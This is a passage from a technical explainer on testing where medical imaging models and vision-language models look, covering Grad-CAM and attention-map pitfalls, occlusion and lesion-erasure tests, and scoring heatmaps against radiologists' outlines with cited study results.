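5. If a region did not affect the output, the model did not process it.

Anyone can check the first premise by looking at the map. Each of the others can fail.

A region may look dark on a map even when its value is substantial, because the colours depend on how the values are scaled. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero and then divides by the highest value on the map. Selvaraju and colleagues also discarded everything below 15 percent of the maximum when they drew boxes around objects. If a map for "nodule or mass" has a value of 10 at a 30 mm mass and 1 at a 6 mm nodule, that threshold removes the nodule, which is at 10 percent of the maximum.

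Attention maps of large scans have an even wider range. NV-Reason-CT passes 13,824 visual tokens to its language model, so if all the attention were spread equally across them, each would have a weight of 0.00007. Suppose the token with the man's nodule has ten times that weight, and a patch of empty background has a weight of 0.05. The nodule would be at 1.4 percent of the colour scale, which looks the same as zero, so an investigator needs the numerical weights.

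Even a value of exactly zero does not necessarily mean that a region had no effect. A zero can also occur when the score is at its ceiling, when gradients cancel in averaging, when the baseline resembles the lesion, or when information arrives through a neighbouring patch. Another region can also mask a region's influence. Suppose a network bases its nodule score only on the most suspicious spot, and it rates one nodule at 0.9 and another at 0.8. The gradient for the second nodule is zero, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also give all the credit to the first. Without the first nodule, however, the second would have produced a score of 0.8.

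The map may also be computed for the wrong output. Selvaraju and colleagues show a heatmap for a caption that a network wrote for a photograph. The heatmap is bright over a man and a pizza but not over a woman nearby, whom the caption does not mention. Similarly, a map computed from the words of a radiology report may be dim over a nodule that the report omits, regardless of what the model computed about the nodule.

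Maps are similarly hard to interpret when the result is normal. "There is no nodule" is a statement about the whole of both lungs, and there is no lesion for the map to highlight. A correct reading of healthy lungs should produce an evenly dark map, but the map may look the same when the model has missed something.

The map for the missed finding is more useful, even if the model gave that finding a low score. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network assigned a probability of more than 99.99 percent to "airliner". The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still located both animals. So a map can highlight the region of a finding even when the model scores that finding low. It is less clear how often this happens with real misses, partly because researchers may leave them out of their evaluations. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest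 X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, evaluates maps only on questions that the models answered correctly.

The last premise fails because a network processes even the regions that have no effect on its output. A convolutional network applies its filters to every pixel it receives, and an encoder like NV-Reason-CT's does the same with every patch. In the 2 × 2 example, the network computed both feature maps in the top right cell and found neither pattern, so the zero there is a result of processing the region. If the crop had left out the nodule, the map would have no value for it, but software that lays the map over the full scan might show that area as dark too. Unlike a heatmap alone, a coverage record can show whether a dark area was processed or left out.

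If a map is for the right finding, keeps negative values, and divides the score exactly among the cells, a value near zero means that the cell added little to that score. This shows only how much the model relied on the region for one answer. For most other maps, even this conclusion needs a test, such as hiding parts of the image, which *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) uses to audit the heatmaps of medical VLMs.

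### Markers, tubes and other shortcuts

A highlighted region in the wrong place can be more informative than an unhighlighted one. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (Draelos and Carin, 2021) describes how John Zech and colleagues used class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, on a network that predicted pneumonia from chest X-rays. The network was using metal markers and traces of image processing that revealed which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

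Selvaraju and colleagues found a similar shortcut in a classifier they had trained to tell photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses. The maps were bright over faces and hairstyles, and the training pictures showed mostly male doctors and female nurses. When the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 percent, which is good evidence that the maps had revealed a real fault.

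Shortcuts also cause misses. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes models that detect a collapsed lung from the chest drain used to treat it, and fail when there is no drain. If the maps for correctly detected cases are bright over the drain, a hospital should expect the model to miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. A hospital could therefore learn more about future misses from a few dozen maps of successful readings than from a dark map of one missed case.

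### Models that weight their slices

In some models, a low weight does limit how much a region can affect the answer. These models process each slice or patch separately and then combine the results in a weighted sum. If slice *h* has a weight *a*ₕ and would have a score of *s*ₕ by itself, the score for the whole scan is

*y* = *a*₁*s*₁ + *a*₂*s*₂ + … + *b*.

If a slice has a weight of 0.001 and all slice scores are between -10 and 10, that slice can raise or lower the scan's score by at most 0.01. A nodule that appears only on that slice could therefore hardly have raised the scan's score.

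AxialNet, the chest CT model in Draelos and Carin's 2021 paper, is the simplest case because it gives every slice the same weight. It divides 405 slices into 135 groups of three, scores each group for each abnormality, and averages the scores. An investigator can read each group's contribution from its score, and Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows exactly which locations within the slices contributed. Averaging also dilutes small findings. If a nodule appears in only one group and raises that group's score by 20, the score for the scan goes up by 20/135, or about 0.15.

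The Medical Slice Transformer (MST), described in *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025), learns its weights instead. An image encoder, DINOv2, turns each slice into one vector. A single-layer transformer then combines the vectors in a summary token, which gives the diagnosis. Each value in the heatmap is a patch's attention weight multiplied by the attention weight of its slice. A patch with a weight of 0.1 in a slice with a weight of 0.4 gets 0.04, while a patch with a weight of 0.5 in a slice with a weight of 0.001 gets only 0.0005.

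They compared these maps with Grad-CAM maps from ResNet50, a three-dimensional convolutional network. For each of three collections of scans, a radiologist rated 50 maps from each model without knowing which model had produced them. The radiologist judged whether each map highlighted a slice containing the lesion and whether it pointed to the lesion's core.

| Scans | Right slice, Grad-CAM | Right slice, MST | Lesion's core, Grad-CAM | Lesion's core, MST |
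|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0 | 26 |
| Chest CT | 14 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 0 | 28 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 37 of 150 | 136 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 57 of 150 |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it does not show that attention maps are better than Grad-CAM maps. The maps came from different networks, so the ResNet may have used other parts of the scans. Müller-Franzes and colleagues also describe their Grad-CAM as multiplying activations by the corresponding gradients, which sounds closer to HiResCAM than to Selvaraju and colleagues' version. Finally, the radiologist judged whether the maps were plausible, meaning they matched what a clinician would expect. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness to the model's calculation.

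The chest CT task was also easier than searching a whole scan. Each input was a block of 32 slices centred on a known nodule, and the model only had to classify the nodule as benign or malignant. The part of MST that weights the slices has no information about their order, so it could not have scored well simply by favouring the middle of the block. The image encoder does receive the position of each patch within a slice, and favouring the centre might have helped it find the core.

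MST's slice weights are better evidence than its patch weights. The slices do not exchange information before the single layer combines them, so a slice can affect the summary token only through its own weights. The published maps average these weights over 12 or 16 heads, but with 12 heads, no head's weight can exceed 0.012 if the average is 0.001. A low weight limits a slice's influence less strictly than in the simple sum, because a long content vector can partly make up for it. The patch weights come from the last layer of an encoder that has already mixed the patches many times, so a dark patch in a bright slice is much weaker evidence than a dark slice. On the knee scans, the maps highlighted the right slice 47 times out of 50 but the core of the tear only 3 times.

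If a nodule detector built like MST had missed the man's nodule, the slice weights would help locate the fault. If every slice showing the nodule had a near-zero weight, the nodule would have had little chance to affect the answer, even though the model had processed those slices to calculate their weights. The fault would then probably be in the encoder or the weighting. If the weights were high, the slices would have reached the final step, and the investigator would have to check whether their vectors contained any trace of the nodule.

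## Finding which regions an answer depends on by hiding them

An investigator can also test a model by changing part of the scan and running the model again. The change in the answer measures reliance, which is how much the answer depends on that region's content. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal values, so it works on closed products too.

### The occlusion test

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and recorded a classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most likely answer became "tennis ball".

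On a chest X-ray, the test could run as follows:

1. Run the model on the unchanged image and record its score for the finding.
2. Divide the image into a grid, for example of 16 × 16 patches.
3. Replace one patch with a fill, such as uniform grey, and record the new score.
4. Restore that patch and repeat with the next one.
5. Colour each patch by the change in score.

If *f*(*x*) is the score for image *x*, and *x*₋ₚ is the same image with patch *p* replaced, the value on the map is

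*φ*ₚ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₋ₚ).

A positive value means the patch's content raised the score, and a negative value means it lowered it. Negative values matter for missed findings. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, Grad-CAM left the nodule's cell blank. If the fill resembles neither a round shape nor a vessel, an occlusion map would show −4 there, correctly marking the nodule as the cause of the wrong answer.

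The investigator should record scores, because a yes-or-no answer may stay the same while the score changes a lot. Suppose the model gave the 60-year-old man's scan a nodule score of 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5, and hiding the nodule lowers the score to 0.15. The answer is "no" both times, but the drop shows the model responded to the nodule. If the score instead stays the same to the last decimal, the nodule may never have reached the model, since replacing even an unimportant patch usually changes a few digits. A coverage record could confirm this.

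Hiding each cell of a 16 × 16 grid in turn takes 256 runs, plus one for the unchanged image. For a scan volume, hiding each of NV-Reason-CT's 13,824 patches in turn would take almost four hours at one second per run. If a radiologist has already outlined the missed nodule, the investigator can hide only the nodule and compare that run with one on the unchanged scan.

### Fills that look like disease

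Any value used to fill a hidden region represents some material. On NV-Reason-CT's input scale, water is 0 and air is −1, so a patch of zeros in the lung would look like a solid 16 mm lump. A patch of −1 would look like a pocket of air, which can also be a sign of disease. In either case, the score could change because of what the investigator put in.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain MRI that a classifier correctly labelled "tumor". Blacking out patches away from the tumour changed the label to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. The classifier generally drifted towards "healthy" on masked scans. An occlusion map of such a classifier could mark healthy brain as evidence for a tumour.

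Covering a region with grey causes similar problems. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model with attention heads that focused on annotations in the corner of the image. Covering the annotation with the image's mean grey raised attention to the lungs 7.8-fold, but it also raised attention to the corner because the grey patch stood out. Inpainting the area, which means filling it with realistic texture, lowered attention to the corner in 158 of 200 images. It raised attention to the lungs only 1.34-fold on average, so the grey patch had greatly exaggerated the effect of hiding the annotation.

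A blurred fill avoids sharp edges but leaves some of the original information. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) found in *RISE* that a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings and the coarse shading that remains. A blurred 30 mm mass would still be a pale smudge in the lung. Blurring therefore makes the classifier's output less likely to change because of the fill itself, but the output may also fail to change because the finding is still partly visible.

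Sridhar and colleagues propose correcting the model's output with a small linear layer, trained on masked images to reproduce the model's answers on the unmasked ones. This removes much of the average drift without retraining the model, but it requires the model's raw scores, which closed products may not provide.

The most direct way to correct for the fill's own effect is to hide an area of ordinary tissue of the same size and shape, using the same fill, and subtract the resulting change in score. If hiding the nodule lowers the score by 0.26 and hiding a similar piece of healthy lung lowers it by 0.20, only 0.06 is specific to the nodule. The subtraction assumes that the fill disturbs the model equally in both places. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) warns that nobody knows which fill is neutral on medical images. The control is still useful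 because it measures the disturbance from whichever fill is used.

### Patches larger than the lesion

On a radiograph 430 mm wide, each patch in a 16 × 16 grid is 27 mm across, and a 6 mm nodule fills only 4 percent of a patch. If hiding that patch changes the score, the cause could be a rib or vessel in the patch rather than the nodule. Using 6 mm patches would take about 5,200 runs of the AI system, and a nodule at the corner where four patches meet would still never be completely hidden. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on a photograph of a cat and chose 35 pixels as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

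Blurring a patch does not show which structure inside it mattered. Neither does a matched control region, which shows only the usual effect of hiding that much tissue. With a reference mask, the investigator can hide only the lesion, then hide a ring of tissue around it and leave the lesion visible. If the answer changes a lot when the lesion is hidden and only a little when the ring is hidden, that would suggest the answer depends on the lesion itself.

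### When either of two lesions is enough

Suppose a scan shows a mass in the left lung and a nodule in the right, and a classifier scores the scan 0.95 for "abnormal" if at least one lesion is visible and 0.05 if both are hidden.

| Hidden | Score for "abnormal" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | |
| Mass only | 0.95 | 0 |
| Nodule only | 0.95 | 0 |
| Mass and nodule | 0.05 | 0.90 |

An ordinary occlusion map of this scan is blank, even though the answer depends entirely on the two lesions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that occlusion measures each patch's effect only when every other patch is visible, so it doesn't measure how the classifier would respond to the nodule if the mass were hidden.

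*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested models on questions about long documents in which the same fact appeared on more than one page. For 41 to 56 percent of the questions, hiding one copy left the answer unchanged, but hiding every copy changed it. The rate on scans could be quite different, but disease often has several visible signs, so hiding one sign may also leave the answer unchanged.

Testing every pair of patches would reveal the dependence, but a 16 × 16 grid has 32,640 pairs. Starting with large groups takes fewer tests. In this example, hiding either lung alone does not change the score, but hiding both lowers it by 0.90. The investigator can then keep the left lung hidden and hide the right lung one patch at a time, which reveals the nodule.

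RISE tests random groups. Petsiuk and colleagues start with a 7 × 7 grid and keep or hide each cell with equal probability. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, shift it by a random distance, and run the model on what remains visible. After thousands of such masks, a pixel's value is the model's average score over the runs in which that pixel was visible:

*S*(*λ*) ≈ (1 / (*N* × *p*)) × Σᵢ *f*(*x* ⊙ *M*ᵢ) × *M*ᵢ(*λ*).

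Here *M*ᵢ(*λ*) is 1 if mask *i* shows pixel *λ* and 0 if the mask hides it, *x* ⊙ *M*ᵢ is the masked image, *N* is the number of masks, and *p* is the chance that a pixel is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another.

If the two lesions are in different cells and we ignore the soft edges, the score is 0.95 whenever either lesion is visible, so the nodule and the mass each have a value of 0.95. In RISE, a pixel that doesn't affect the score, such as one in a healthy spot, has a value equal to the average score over all masks, not zero. At least one lesion is visible in three-quarters of the masks, so that average is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725. Both lesions therefore stand out on the map.

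RISE is more prone to the fill problem because it hides about half the image in each run, and Sridhar and colleagues found that the drift depends strongly on how much of the image is masked. Its cells are also coarse. They would be 61 mm wide on a 430 mm radiograph, so two nodules close together would usually be hidden or shown together.

Some methods search instead for the smallest region sufficient to preserve the answer. In this example, the resulting map could mark the mass and leave the nodule blank. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) reports this behaviour in a test with two image patches, either of which was sufficient. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) found the same with photographs of several similar objects, and describes the result as correct for a method that looks for the smallest sufficient region.

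### Chest X-rays with the finding blacked out

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues applied the test to findings that radiologists had marked with a box. For 452 cases, they named a finding that was present, such as pneumonia, and asked models whether it was there. They then blacked out the boxed area, asked again, and measured the share of correct "yes" answers that changed.

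They also blacked out a rectangle of the same size in a far corner of the image, and another at a matched position, usually the box's mirror image on the other side of the chest. Two radiologists read 100 of the cases under the same conditions, although only one read the images with the matched rectangle. The control columns below are calculated from the published shares of answers that stayed the same.

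| Reader | Marked box hidden | Corner hidden | Matched position hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| RAD-DINO (image classifier) | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Radiologist A (100 cases) | 38.4% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Radiologist B (100 cases) | 13.3% | 0% | not tested |

The controls considerably change the interpretation of Qwen3-VL-32B's results, because hiding the finding changed only 4 percentage points more of its answers than hiding the matched position. For MedGemma-1.5-4B, the difference was 18 points. These differences may be too small, because a mirrored rectangle can cover real evidence when disease affects both lungs. Using a corner rectangle as the control can make the difference too large, because blacking out a nearly empty corner disturbs the image less.

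Some answers stayed the same because the finding was still visible elsewhere in the scan. In 176 of the cases, the radiologists had drawn more than one box for the finding, and Lotfinia and colleagues hid only one at a time. In the cases with a single box, the share of changed answers was higher for Gemma-4-26B (37.6 percent), barely higher for MedGemma-1.5-4B (35.3 percent), and lower for Qwen3-VL-32B (13.3 percent).

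The measure also does not capture changes in confidence that leave the answer the same, so some "unchanged" answers may have lost a good deal of support. MedGemma-1.5-4B's average confidence in its original answer was 99.7 percent where the answer stayed the same and 95.0 percent where it changed. Because the measure starts from correct answers, it gives no direct information about findings that a model missed.

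The radiologists' results are the best reason not to equate low reliance with "not examined". Radiologist B changed only 13.3 percent of their correct answers, yet had correctly identified the finding on 90 of the 100 intact images, compared with 86 for Radiologist A. Nobody tracked their eyes, but it is hard to believe that Radiologist B found so many abnormalities without looking at them. Lotfinia and colleagues encouraged stable answers by asking the readers to give their best judgement from the rest of the image when a rectangle covered the part they needed. They also placed rectangles only on images with the finding, so a reader who noticed the pattern could have guessed that the finding was present.

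Radiologist A also judged that only 50 of the 100 boxes covered the finding's main location. On those 50 boxes, the share of changed answers rose to 62.2 percent for Radiologist A and 24.4 percent for Radiologist B, while the three multimodal models in the table ranged from 18.9 to 35.9 percent. Part of the low reliance therefore came from hiding the wrong place. An investigator should have someone check the outline of the hidden region before drawing conclusions from an unchanged answer.

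For one model, LLaVA-Med-7B, the results show that its answers did not depend on any region of the image. Every answer it gave was "yes", whichever part of the image was hidden, and even when Lotfinia and colleagues substituted another patient's X-ray without the finding. The image had still reached the model, adding 578 tokens to its input.

### Guessing what is behind the patch

A model can also keep its answer by inferring the hidden finding from the rest of the image. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on chest X-rays with the lungs removed, using a rectangular box to hide their outline. The classifiers still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. Simple models given only the patient's age and sex and the type of view reached 0.72 and 0.60. A radiology resident who read images with the lungs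 removed, either by a box or along their outline, found 2 of 35 conditions, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible.

The classifiers were evidently using clues that the resident did not. When Sourget and colleagues tested the classifiers on intact X-rays from another collection, the AUC fell to 0.52–0.58, close to guessing. Many of the clues were therefore probably specific to the original hospital's images. Classifiers trained on full X-rays also did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. Saliency maps highlighted a pacemaker in one case of an enlarged heart, but in others they highlighted the edges of the image for no obvious reason.

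A blurred fill or a matched control region does not solve this problem, because the clues stay visible and the answer can stay the same even when the lesion is hidden. Replacing the whole X-ray with one from a patient without the finding removes the clues, and in Lotfinia and colleagues' study this changed about half of the correct answers from Gemma-4-26B, MedGemma-1.5-4B and Qwen3-VL-32B. But a whole-image swap cannot show which region the answer depended on, because it changes every region at once.

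### Erasing a lesion realistically

A counterfactual image is a scan edited to add or remove a finding while keeping the rest the same. Researchers add synthetic lesions to map where a system performs poorly. Removing a lesion works like an occlusion test, except that the filled-in area should look like healthy tissue.

In November 2026, Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, used inpainting software to erase 219 lesions from colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and other scans. Each lesion also had a control image, in which the software replaced an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. Gurram's main measure, the evidence sensitivity gap, is

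ESG = *P*(denies or refers | lesion erased) − *P*(denies or refers | control edit),

where "refers" means that the model passes the case to a human. A model that always reports a lesion gets zero, and so does one that denies a lesion whenever it detects an edit.

Nine leading commercial models still reported between 41.1 percent (Gemini 4 Argon) and 61.6 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the erased lesions. Their gaps ranged from 0.470 down to 0.269. MedScope-4B, a small model that Gurram trained on edited images, reported 9.6 percent and had a gap of 0.758.

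These figures overstate how often the commercial models were guessing, because erasure did not always remove the finding convincingly. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images had been edited, could hardly tell them from the others, but they still reported the finding on 35 of 64 readings of erased images. Some of these reports were overcalls, since on chest X-rays the trainees reported a finding in 9 of 12 readings after erasure and in 7 of 12 readings of healthy images. Colonoscopy was the only image type where erasure brought their reports down to about the healthy level (3 of 12 readings, against 2 of 12), so its result is the most trustworthy. There, the commercial models together reported 96 percent of the intact polyps and 45 percent of the erased ones, so they would have given nearly half of their "yes" answers even without the polyp.

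Control edits were also necessary in training. When Gurram trained a version of the model on erased lesions without them, it learned to treat edited images as having no lesion. When an unfamiliar editing tool altered tissue elsewhere in the image, this version reported no lesion for 43.2 percent of 125 intact lesions, compared with 16.0 to 23.2 percent for versions trained with control edits.

Gurram also tested whether the model held information that its answers did not use. In 54 validation cases, the untrained model behind MedScope-4B denied or referred erased lesions only 2 percentage points more often than intact lesions with an edited ring around them. A linear probe of the model's internal values separated the same two kinds of image by at least 55 points. The sample is small, and the model's gap on the main test was larger, at 0.338. The result does agree with Kale and Bajwa's probes.

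MedScope-4B answered "no" for all 48 X-rays with a pneumothorax in a new collection, so there was no "yes" that erasing the pneumothorax could change to "no". Gurram traced the failure to the training data. Only 54 of about 7,000 chest X-ray examples in the first training stage asked about pneumothorax. The correct answer to 80 percent of those was "no", and the positive examples came from 4 images. An earlier version had found 40 percent of the cases at full resolution, but the last training stage removed that ability. The validation set could not reveal the loss because it contained no pneumothorax cases.

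Gurram came to this explanation after the failure, but then tested it by retraining the model, adding 150 patients with pneumothorax and 150 without it to every stage of training. The retrained model found 53 of 100 pneumothoraxes in other patients, where the original found none, and raised 5 false alarms on 100 X-rays without one. The image encoder was frozen in both versions, so they received identical visual tokens from each X-ray. The original model had therefore received enough information to find the pneumothorax in those 53 patients but had not learned to use it.

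## How heatmaps fare when tested

An occlusion map of a chest X-ray can take hundreds of runs of the model, while an attention map needs only one. If attention maps reliably marked the regions an answer depends on, the slower test would rarely be needed. Researchers check this by comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines and, less often, with occlusion maps of the same images.

### Scoring a map against an outline

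To compute many scores, the software first turns the heatmap into a highlighted region *H*, usually by keeping every pixel above a threshold. It then compares *H* with the reference mask *M*.

Overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is the area that *H* and *M* share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = |*H* ∩ *M*| / |*H* ∪ *M*|.

The highlighted share of the lesion is |*H* ∩ *M*| / |*M*|. Some papers call this "coverage", but it does not measure how much of the scan reached the model.

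The pointing game and attribution mass inside the mask can both be computed without a threshold. The pointing game counts a hit if the highest point on the map falls inside the mask. Attribution mass inside the mask is the sum of the map's values there divided by the total for the whole map.

Suppose an X-ray is divided into 256 patches and a lesion fills 4 of them. Each of the three maps below gives nearly equal values to the patches it highlights and zero to the rest.

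| Map | IoU | Pointing game | Mass inside the mask | Share of lesion highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 patches, 3 on the lesion, peak beside it | 27% | Miss | 30% | 75% |
| The whole chest (100 patches), peak over the heart | 4% | Miss | 4% | 100% |
| One patch, on the lesion | 25% | Hit | 100% | 25% |

Ranking the maps by the last column alone would put the useless second map first. The same problem occurs with real maps. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Guangzhi Xiong and colleagues report that one method, gradient-weighted attention, highlighted 100 percent of the marked area on one set of X-rays. Its IoU was only 7.7 percent because it highlighted an area many times larger than the finding.

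The threshold also affects the score. When Xiong and colleagues tuned it separately for each method and model, the average IoU of integrated gradients rose from 13 to 26 percent, although the maps had not changed. The size of the box also limits the score. A box with *ρ* times the area of the lesion can't have an IoU above 1/*ρ*, however well it is centred. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) found that the boxes from class activation maps typically had 5.9 times the area of the radiologist's box, which limits the IoU to 17 percent.

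### Four controls

A map can score well because a disease tends to appear in the same place. An enlarged heart, for example, is always near the middle of the chest. Qiu tested for this by keeping the size of each box produced from a model's heatmap and either shifting the box, placing it at random or fixing it at the centre of the image. For enlarged hearts, the centred box met a loose criterion every time, so a perfect score on that finding under the same criterion is not evidence that the map is accurate.

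Qiu then compared class activation maps and Grad-CAM with the strongest of these controls for each finding. The heatmaps beat the control on two to four of seven findings in ChestX-ray14, a large public collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on two of eight in CheXlocalize, a smaller set in which radiologists outlined the findings. Three radiologists beat the control on four to seven findings, so it is difficult but possible to beat.

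Other researchers move the reference box instead of changing the map. If a map scores no higher on the true box than on a shifted one, it has not located the finding.

A shuffled control breaks the match between map and mask, for example by scoring each mask against another patient's map. Heatmaps outscore this control only if their bright areas follow the individual image. Scrambling the pixels within each map is an easier test, because a map that always lit up the middle of the chest would pass.

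In a randomised-weights test, the researcher replaces some or all of the model's learned weights with random numbers and draws the heatmap again. If the new map looks much the same as the original, the original was showing the edges and contrasts of the image rather than anything the model had learned about disease.

A template is an average of where radiologists have marked a disease in many other patients. For a common disease, it is the hardest location control for a heatmap to beat, because it already contains everything that can be known about the location without looking at the patient's image.

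### Earlier tests on classifiers

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays with pneumothorax or pneumonia. They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel of the lesion ranks above every other pixel. The best map reached 0.22 for pneumothorax and 0.52 for pneumonia, while networks trained to locate the disease reached 0.40 and 0.60. Five of the eight methods failed the randomised-weights test on the pneumothorax images, and two failed it on the pneumonia images.

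Saporta and colleagues (2022) created CheXlocalize to compare heatmaps with radiologists' markings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same X-rays to show how closely a human could match those outlines. All seven saliency methods did worse than the radiologists across ten kinds of finding, according to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*. Some clinics were already using heatmaps for quality assurance, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*.

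In *Revisiting the Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) searched for subtle changes to X-rays that would alter the prediction but not the heatmap, or the heatmap but not the prediction, and found both. Across seven heatmap methods, the correlation between changes in prediction and changes in heatmap was at most 0.25. They also lowered the AUC of a commercial prototype by 8.6 percent without affecting its heatmaps. Images altered on purpose are not typical of hospital scans, but the result shows that a prediction can change even when the heatmap does not.

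In the largest of these tests, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers, a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer, on the NIH collection. They tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings from CheXlocalize, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the finding's outline for 57.5 percent of findings with DenseNet and 38.1 percent with the transformer. When radiologists were asked to mark the most representative point, it fell inside the outline for 88.8 percent.

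Both networks passed the randomised-weights test. After the researchers randomised only the final layer's weights, the DenseNet maps had a correlation of 0.03 with the originals. A map can therefore depend on what a network has learned and still often highlight the wrong place.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a map could help detect a wrong answer. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of its mass inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A map with 90 percent of its mass in a chest that fills 60 percent of the image would score 1.5, and a uniform map would score 1. Adding this score to an error detector based on the model's confidence never improved the detector's AUC by more than about 0.01.

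In Hanoi, 56.6 percent of DenseNet's positive answers were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half lowered that to 42.1 percent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3 percent. On the NIH images, selecting by map concentration gave a slightly higher false alarm rate than keeping every answer (64.8 percent against 63.6). A false alarm often comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its map looks as sensible as the map of a correct answer.

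### *Attention Without Grounding*

Binesh Sadanandan and Vahid Behzadan of the University of New Haven tested the heatmaps of VLMs in *Attention Without Grounding* (July 2026). They focused on Google's MedGemma-4B, both the original and versions they had fine-tuned with adapters to answer reworded questions consistently. For comparison, they added the radiology model LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. As positive controls, they used Grad-CAM maps from two chest X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet and a ResNet. If the classifiers' maps passed and the VLMs' maps failed, the test itself was unlikely to be at fault.

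The first images were 637 cases from PadChest, a Spanish collection, each with a box drawn by a radiologist. The researchers took the attention from the last word of the question to the 256 visual tokens, averaged it over several layers, and kept the highest tenth. They then scored this area against the radiologist's box and three control boxes.

| Box | Attention coverage, original MedGemma |
|---|---|
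| True box | 3.7% |
| Shifted box | 4.2% |
| Box of random size | 4.8% |
| Random box far away | 5.2% |

The true box scored lowest, and in the fine-tuned versions it also scored no higher than the controls. If the score is the share of each box that is highlighted, a randomly scattered highlight would average 10 percent. All four figures are well below that, so much of the attention probably fell outside every kind of box, perhaps on the plain background patches that large image encoders use to store information.

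On 643 CheXlocalize samples, no VLM heatmap had more than 22 percent of its mass inside the radiologist's mask. Attention multiplied by its gradient did best in the pointing game, hitting 44 to 51 percent of findings. Attention rollout and the raw attention of Qwen3-VL hit almost none.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also made an occlusion map of each PadChest image and compared it with the attention map using a rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if both maps rank the patches in the same order of importance, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

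| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, original | −0.098 |
| MedGemma-4B, adapters in five layers | −0.050 |
| MedGemma-4B, adapters in all layers | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 |

LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the image 99.1 percent of the time, so hiding a patch hardly changed its output, and its occlusion map contained very little for its heatmaps to agree with. Its positive result is therefore not evidence that the heatmaps are reliable.

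Integrated gradients and rollout also failed to match occlusion, as raw attention had. When the researchers counted only how much hiding a patch changed the answer's score, and not whether the score rose or fell, integrated gradients had correlations of −0.21 to −0.28 with occlusion in the three MedGemma versions, and rollout's were similar. The researchers concluded that the heatmaps are "reassuring but not faithful".

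### Checking that conclusion against the tables

According to the abstract, overlap with the true region never beats the shifted or random controls. This holds for the boxes on PadChest, where MedGemma's attention was no better on the true box than on the shifted one. It was not clearly worse either, since the shifted box's 4.2 percent is inside the confidence interval for the true box (3.1 to 4.4 percent).

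On CheXlocalize, several maps beat shuffled ones. The share of raw attention inside the mask was 4.3 to 6.6 percentage points higher than for the shuffled control, depending on the version of MedGemma. In the version with adapters in all layers, attention multiplied by its gradient had a statistically clear advantage on at least one measure for eight of the ten findings. Of the other two, one had only eight examples and the other had only one. These maps therefore contain some information about where the disease is.

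The limit of 22 percent is less damning than it sounds, because a positive control scored about the same as a map that was supposed to fail. The control, one of the two classifiers, had 20.9 percent of its mass inside the mask and hit 37.5 percent of findings in the pointing game. The raw attention of the most heavily adapted MedGemma, which was supposed to fail, had 21.4 percent of its mass inside the mask and hit 42.9 percent of findings.

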